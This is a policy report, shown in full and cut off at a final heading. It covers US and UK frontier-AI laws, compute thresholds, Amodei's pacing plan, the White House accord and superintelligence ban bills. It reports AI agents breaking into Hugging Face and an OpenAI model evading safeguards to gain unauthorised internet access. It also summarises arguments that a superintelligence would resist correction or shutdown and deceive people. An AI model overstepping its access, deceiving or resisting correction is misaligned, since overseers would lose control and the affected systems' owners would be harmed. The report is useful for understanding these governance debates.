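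Legislators chose this narrow definition. Amendments limited some categories to incidents causing actual harm and reduced the maximum fine from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. RAISE uses the same definition, so its shorter deadline would have made no difference. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. In August 2026, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the break-in, blaming its lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026).

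A separate dispute is about whether OpenAI met its duty to follow its own framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6, first as a preview, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, counts at least three violations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and it did assess the models under an older internal framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control.

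SB 53 had made OpenAI publish its promises, so the public could spot the missing tiers, as the law's supporters had hoped. But a company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write vague ones. New York's law calls for frameworks that describe the company's methods "in detail", which may help a little. Neither state requires an outside audit. Companies need only disclose how far they involved third parties, and they don't have to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access. The Carnegie report therefore recommends that California build up independent evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

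### Where to draw the line

All three laws use training computation to pick out the models that matter most. For a typical language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word in the training text. The computer performs about two of these operations to process the token and about four to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations. European law would presume that this model poses systemic risk, but it would not count as a frontier model in California or New York.

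A threshold like this has practical advantages. A company can calculate how much computation it will use before it starts training, and very large runs need chips and electricity that are hard to hide. For several years, more computation also led to better models fairly predictably, so, as Caputo notes, regulators could anticipate advances and leave small companies alone. But Anderljung and Korinek called the threshold only a first step, since computation is a rough proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a rough proxy for risk.

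Later training makes the count harder to interpret. After the initial run, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. SB 53 and RAISE include this work in the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates from 2025 that it used 10 to 20% of all training computation, and observers expected the share to grow. At 20%, the model in the example would reach 7.5 × 10^25 operations, and it would cross the American threshold only if later training exceeded 40% of the total. The same base model could fall inside or outside the law depending on how much further training its developer gave it.

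Somebody also has to decide which computation counts toward the total. If a run fails two-thirds of the way through and the company starts again, counting the lost work would raise the example from 6 × 10^25 to about 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation an older model uses to generate training data for a new one, or the computation a model uses to learn after release. Each question has several defensible answers, and a company near the threshold would prefer the one that keeps it below.

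Longer reasoning at run time is a bigger problem because it isn't training. In September 2024, shortly before the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and generally does better when given more time. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 training operations. A company can also run dozens of small models together on one task. Both methods make a system more capable without adding to the count of training operations. Caputo thinks the AI Act's phrase about cumulative computation used for training would need stretching to cover such gains.

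A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more and more ordinary models will pass it, and regulators will spend their time on companies well behind the frontier.

Lawmakers anticipated some of this. The California Report called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised governments to be ready to replace the measure itself as well as the number. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, though the legislature would still have to adopt them. The European Commission can classify a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk if it is capable enough. Caputo expects the number to matter more in practice than the law's wording suggests, because an office with few staff needs a clear cutoff.

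### Making the company the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these calculations by deciding which companies to regulate instead of which models. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Once a company qualified, the rules could reach everything it did, including small reasoning models, groups of agents and systems it never released. Legislators would also find spending easier to follow than training methods, and would have to revise the trigger less often.

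Ball and Ramakrishnan take the idea from finance. A drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly managed, so the law supervises the bank itself. They think a frontier developer is more like the bank. Suppose it has one powerful agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model trained on dangerous biological data. Neither may be alarming alone, but the danger could be serious if the agent gained access to the weaker model. Only a rule on the whole company would require anyone to consider the combination.

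Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if regulation applied only to models found to have a dangerous ability, a company could escape it by not looking for such abilities. Governments still depend on developers for much of what they know about these risks, so they shouldn't discourage companies from looking.

The American laws have moved partway towards this approach. The original RAISE Act used the cost of computation to decide which developers it covered. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed to replace that test with the $500 million revenue requirement. But both states kept the 10^26 threshold, and a developer takes on the full duties only if it meets both tests. A rich company would therefore avoid those duties if all its models stayed below the threshold, even if the models reasoned very well.

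Revenue is also a poor guide to how advanced a company's research is. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product yet would count as a small developer in California and New York, so it would not have to publish a safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it.

The $1 billion trigger would, by design, exempt a company that cheaply reproduces what the leaders discovered at great expense, even if its model is as dangerous as the leaders' models. California's legislature acknowledged this problem in the opening findings of SB 53, where it said that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

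## The case for slowing development without stopping it

SB 53, RAISE and the AI Act make frontier developers assess risks and report accidents, but none of them limits how fast a company may improve its models. Supporters of pacing want such a limit, to leave time to make each new generation of models safe.

The best-known advocate of pacing is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company. He set out his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). By pacing, he means that companies take enough time to safeguard their models and align them (get them to reliably do what people intend), and that outside evaluators confirm the work. Amodei has a large financial stake in the outcome, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that the head of the company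 winning the race shouldn't set its pace.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Campaigners were calling for a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thinks this made little sense then, because researchers would have had no good use for the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive or hack. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers can learn directly from what goes wrong. Amodei believes spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

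His argument about 2023 is stronger for laboratory research than for government. Officials could have used a pause to write laws or work out how to verify an agreement, and neither task depends on having advanced models to study.

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of two developments that persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

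The other was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Amodei says it has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

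### From an employees' letter to a three-step plan

In a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier AI companies had already asked for a way to slow down. The letter had 1,134 signatures by July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon reached 1,171. Signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a vice president for AI safety at Google.

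The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no means of slowing everyone together. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms even before the government gets involved.

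Amodei's September essay turned this request into a plan with three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

Amodei would start by having every frontier company admit embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and cites bank regulators, who sometimes place supervisors inside the banks they oversee.

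Anthropic committed to this step immediately and in October gave six METR staff employee-like access. As it explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR and three other organisations. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal authority, these evaluators have access because the companies agreed to it.

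Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law, for example, generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, especially China's, to the extent that they can verify compliance. Amodei would keep controls on chip exports to China in the meantime. In his second essay he welcomed a White House agreement to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

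### Five principles for a law

By June 2026 Amodei already wanted governments to be able to block dangerous AI, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. His November essay goes further and outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quote its five principles at length:

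- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and audit.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Neither California nor New York gives its officials that power.
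- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry, for instance by blocking models that reach a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

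Amodei wants this law to be a minimum. States could go further in most areas, and a company that complied could still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The power to block a model would be hard to use well. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still weak. He supports the power anyway, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

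### How a speed limit would work

Noah Smith, an economics writer who introduced the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self improvement*, calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the pacing debate. A law can't simply forbid it, because AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as filtering data or making chips calculate more efficiently. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

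As the dividing line, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models.

A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research, and a company could build the next model in 120 days with its help. If the company has to rely on the old model for the first 60 days, it completes only as much work as the new one would have made possible in 30. The next model therefore takes 150 days. In general:

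delay per generation = waiting period × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

Suppose researchers must wait 60 days before they can use a new model. If research goes 1.1 times as fast with that model as with the old one, the wait delays the next model by about 5 days. If research goes 10 times as fast, the delay is 54 days. A waiting period therefore slows development only slightly while AI gives researchers modest help, and much more once AI does most of the research.

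Lifland has estimated the delay with a more detailed forecasting model. He assumed that a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous. In the median result, AI would fully automate AI research about 2 months later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. These estimates are very uncertain. The delay might be shorter under Amodei's wording, which covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Unless the law defined that phrase carefully, a company could advance in steps too small to trigger the wait.

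Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that the company can still use a new model for safety and security work during those two weeks. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if maintained throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the same two milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks. The Straits Times says 14 days is much less than Amodei recommends for everyone, and sees the difference as a sign of pressure from investors to keep up in the race.

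Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 staff to safety work and that Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial". Anthropic says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both assessments may be right, because six weeks matters commercially when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

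Voluntary limits are hard to keep when competitors ignore them. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* includes a proposal that each company work out how fast it can safely advance and promise to go no faster. The promise would lapse if keeping it left the company behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. In a close race, companies might invoke that exception often. Amodei similarly wants a law because one unsafe company can endanger the public even if most operate safely.

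### Support from rivals and an accord without legal force

Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and the AI company xAI, responded favourably to the September essay. Parekh adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used to train most frontier models, disagreed, and Washington dismissed the warning as a hoax.

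OpenAI has since moved closer to Amodei's position. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's call for limits on superintelligence on the same day as Amodei's second essay. But a slowdown is easier to endorse in principle than to accept as a particular legal limit, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

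The Trump administration chose a voluntary agreement instead. On September 29, 2026, the president and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

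1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the other three and receives their reports.

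The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord created no new legal requirements, although it states that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

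The outside auditor resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators. But none of the four layers includes a waiting period or any other limit on speed, and the government gained no power to stop a training run. A company could meet all four and develop its models as fast as before, which may be why Huang could sign despite opposing Amodei's plan.

Congress may take up binding rules after Democrats gain control of both chambers in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that Trump would veto anything they passed, so supporters would need enough Republican votes to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that Republicans would cooperate, because they have "seen the consequences of their inaction".

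### Whether slowing down is enough

People who want a ban object that pacing still permits dangerous progress, and that a waiting period only postpones the day when a company builds AI that humans can't control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders is promoting a bill to outlaw superintelligence: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

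Amodei's proposal to let a regulator block unsafe models partly answers this objection, since the regulator could in principle refuse a dangerous system for as long as it stayed dangerous. But this works only if the regulator recognises the danger in time and withstands pressure from the company. Under a ban, the company could not build the system even if the regulator thought it was safe.

Amodei replies that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, doubts that careful engineering is enough and considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

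Lifland also disagrees with Amodei, though he doesn't call for a permanent ban. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Much of the disagreement is about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. If only American companies slowed down, even Amodei's shorter delay could use up their whole lead over China, which by his own account is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He proposes to protect that lead by blocking China's access to chips, chipmaking equipment and remote data centres, and by preventing the theft or copying of American models.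 For the United States to gain the time he wants without falling behind, those measures would have to slow China considerably, or China would have to agree to slow down too.

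## The case for banning superintelligence

Amodei hopes that an extra year or two of research will make very powerful AI safe enough to build. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence want building it to be illegal until somebody knows how to control it, however long that takes.

Four organisations have done much to promote the idea. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, supplied much of the theory. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, organised the best-known open letters, and PauseAI, a network of volunteers, holds protests and lobbies politicians. ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti runs, focuses on legislators. According to its *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI has briefed more than 400 legislators in four countries since late 2024, and over 125 British lawmakers support its campaign.

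### Why supporters want a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI base their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on how developers make AI. Engineers train a model until it does well on its training tasks, but nobody can tell from its parameters what it will pursue in situations unlike its training. A superintelligence could therefore have aims its makers never chose. It would have a reason to resist correction, since it couldn't achieve those aims if someone changed them or switched it off. ControlAI writes, "No method exists to contain or control such a system."

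Few researchers would say they have a proven method for controlling a superintelligence, and they disagree about whether they will have one in time. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the pessimists, because OpenAI failed to contain agents far weaker than a superintelligence. But OpenAI was running those agents with reduced safeguards, and one failure doesn't show that no method can exist. Amodei thinks companies can work one out as they go.

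Engineers normally learn from failure. When a bridge collapses, investigators find out why, and later bridges are stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would get a second attempt at controlling a system that can outwit everyone and doesn't want to be stopped. Tests on weaker models can't settle whether people could control such a system, because the decisive test comes only when the system is already able to defeat them.

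If a failure can't be undone, small risks also add up. Suppose each new superintelligent system had a 2% chance of escaping human control for good, and the risks were independent. The chance of at least one escape would then be:

chance of at least one escape = 1 − 0.98ⁿ, where *n* is the number of systems

If a licensing agency approved 20 systems, each with a 98% chance of being safe, the risk of a permanent disaster would be about 33%. That helps to explain why ControlAI wants to stop superintelligence from being created "by anyone, anywhere". The figures are invented, though, and the risks may not be independent, because a method that controlled one system would probably work on similar ones.

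Some critics doubt that the first serious AI failure would leave no chance to recover. If AI improves gradually, dangerous tendencies should show up in systems that people can still stop, as they did at Hugging Face. Supporters of a ban don't want to depend on such warnings. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The British MP Alex Sobel also refers to warning shots and adds that "we may not get many more".

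Supporters conclude that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to build superintelligence. Someone could accept the argument so far and still reject a ban, believing that a less careful country would build it anyway. Supporters therefore want an international agreement as well as national laws.

### From a six-month pause to a ban with two conditions

The encyclopaedia article *Superintelligence ban* traces the idea to debates early this century, when Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that self-improving AI could escape human oversight. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when FLI published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the time to write shared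 safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk also signed, and announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

Yudkowsky didn't sign. He thought six months was far too short and argued in TIME for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands that year, also rejected a fixed period. It wants a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general systems until developers can build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

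FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, dropped the six-month limit and the comparison with GPT-4, a threshold that would now cover almost all frontier training. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

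The statement combines the strictest possible rule, a ban, with a role for the public. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but most people didn't want it, the ban would stay. The 2023 letter objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", but it gave the public no veto.

The public can veto lifting the ban but cannot lift it alone. If a citizens' assembly voted to go ahead while scientists still thought the system unsafe, nobody could build it. The conditions therefore protect advocates who fear superintelligence from the public decision they would most dread. Someone who puts self-government first might object that the public never got to choose the ban, only whether to end it.

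Neither condition is easy to apply. The statement doesn't specify who would measure public support, or whether a poll would be enough. Scientific consensus also requires evidence, and Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 was that weak models taught researchers little about controlling strong ones. A ban could hold back the research needed to lift it if the same is true of today's models, though Amodei thinks researchers can learn much more from them.

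### The Sanders–Casar bill

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They introduced it on September 23. Sanders compared the AI industry to a driver racing towards a cliff, who should brake and not just ease off the accelerator, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The bill has four main parts:

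- **A permanent ban.** Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence. The ban also covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) notes that the bill lists six such traits, and that one is enough to make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside a company.
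- **A temporary pause.** Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would stop at once. It could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and had set clear rules.
- **A new department.** Companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from it. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.
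- **Penalties.** People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, call the "corporate death penalty", a term for forcing a company to dissolve. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

The pause would affect more companies than the ban on superintelligence would. Its threshold matches the European one, so it would also cover models too small to fall under SB 53. The bill doesn't fix how long the pause would last. Depending on their view of AI, a president could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty, or end it sooner by filling them quickly and approving undemanding rules.

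Sanders presents the bill as a way to take power back from "a handful of Big Tech CEOs". But its ban has no equivalent of the statement's two conditions, and the public would have a say only through Congress. A government department would decide which advanced systems go ahead, advised by a board of experts.

Several employees of AI companies support the bill, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Fortune gave the bill little chance in the then Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it once Democrats take over.

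Casar may first try a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he suggested in November and thought might attract some Republicans. Companies could still use human researchers to build more capable models, at least until Congress passed a wider ban. But the skinny bill would need a clear line between AI that helps researchers and AI that replaces them, and the larger bill never defines recursive self-improvement.

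### The British bill

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on September 8, 2026. According to ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence and create powers to monitor and control AI. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported that the bill would also restrict the precursors of superintelligence and have Britain lead negotiations on an international agreement.

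Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a global agreement. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Their letter describes superintelligence as a threat to national and international security. That framing may appeal to politicians who would find warnings of human extinction hard to believe.

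The government refused, saying that the bill was not the right approach, but it has never dismissed the danger. In December 2025, Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that there was much uncertainty about superintelligent systems but that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers are considering narrower measures against risks to national security.

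Without the government's support, the bill had poor prospects. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. The House of Commons scheduled its second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, for Friday, November 13. Ten Minute Rule bills usually come after other bills on such Fridays, and if time runs out, a single MP can block one by objecting. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that bills from individual members very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

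Supporters of a ban have kept raising the subject. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported that Lake, an MP for the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, would use a separate debate on October 26 to call for restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement. A British ban would bind Google DeepMind's laboratories in London, but most frontier companies train their models elsewhere, so it would help campaigners mainly by setting a precedent for other countries.

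### A lawsuit to stop development

Campaigners in the United States have also gone to court. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The four are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). In their complaint, they cite cyberattacks by AI systems and executives' own warnings that AI could one day destroy humanity. They argue that no other industry is allowed to treat the development of unsafe products as inevitable.

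The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five allegedly unlawful practices, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. A court can order a company to stop an unfair practice even if no statute mentions it, which helps the nonprofits because no California law prohibits superintelligence.

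To win under this law, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, and most of the harm they fear hasn't happened. A judge may also be reluctant to halt a whole industry when the state has just passed SB 53, which allows frontier development and regulates it. The executives' warnings are useful evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but a warning about future systems doesn't prove that today's products are unlawful. The companies had not responded when the nonprofits filed the case.

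The lawsuit has attracted people who didn't support the Sanders–Casar bill. In September, the chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's sponsors but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported. Two months later, his organisation was asking a judge to halt frontier development. The two positions are compatible, because a court order could end once the companies showed that their systems were safe, whereas the bill's ban is permanent. But the suit would leave the decision to one judge, without a vote by the public or its representatives.

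### Whether today's models already qualify

Every version of the ban has to define superintelligence. The sponsors' summary of September 3 covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they introduced three weeks later uses a narrower definition. According to Stan, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

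The change matters because current models may already meet the first test. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts counts among her field's two big open problems. On the day Sanders announced his ban, OpenAI's president said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The term usually means AI that equals humans across most intellectual work.

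The same models fail at a lot of ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 met this standard on 41.3% of projects and GPT-6 Astra on about 21%. The best agent had scored 2.5% a year earlier.

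Whether a score of 41.3% shows that a model can "match" humans depends on which humans the law uses as its standard. The index compares the model with a professional in each field, and by that standard the model fails on most projects. A person without training in architecture or animation would probably do much worse than the model. If the standard is an average person, Fable 5.2 plausibly passes a test that requires matching humans only on a broad range of tasks, and may pass one that requires matching them on most tasks. If the standard is the best expert in each field, no current model comes close in every field, even if one beats every mathematician at some problems.

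Other definitions avoid this difficulty by requiring much greater capability. The *Statement on Superintelligence* describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and ControlAI describes AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation.

| Definition | What it covers | Frontier models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Do not qualify |
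| ControlAI | More powerful than any individual, company or nation | Do not qualify |
| Sanders and Casar, September 3 summary | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks | Arguably qualify |
| Sanders–Casar bill as introduced | Beats humans in most domains or tasks | Depends on which humans |
| The bill's precursor clause | Has any one trait that "could lead to" superintelligence | Qualify, by the sponsors' own account |

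The precursor clause is the broadest, and the traits it lists include an AI's ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers by getting around restrictions, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people and modify its own functions. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said today's models can already hack in this way and "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw models companies already use. It adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations.

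Supporters have a good reason to want such a clause. If the law banned only a system that clearly surpassed humanity, officials couldn't confirm a violation until someone had built one, which the campaigners themselves argue would be too late. An effective ban has to stop companies earlier, but any trait that appears earlier may also appear in models that people use safely every day.

A supporter could also reply that laws often use broad terms and leave an expert agency to define them, and that the new department could replace "greatly accelerate" with a measurable test. This reply works better for the licensing rules than for the criminal ones. People who risk 20 years in prison need to know in advance what is illegal, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague. The sponsors could partly fix this by allowing prosecution only after the department had published its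 tests. They would also need to explain what happens to existing models. Their summary mentions removing dangerous capabilities, which suggests that companies could alter some models and keep using them.

### Lost benefits and a ban without an end

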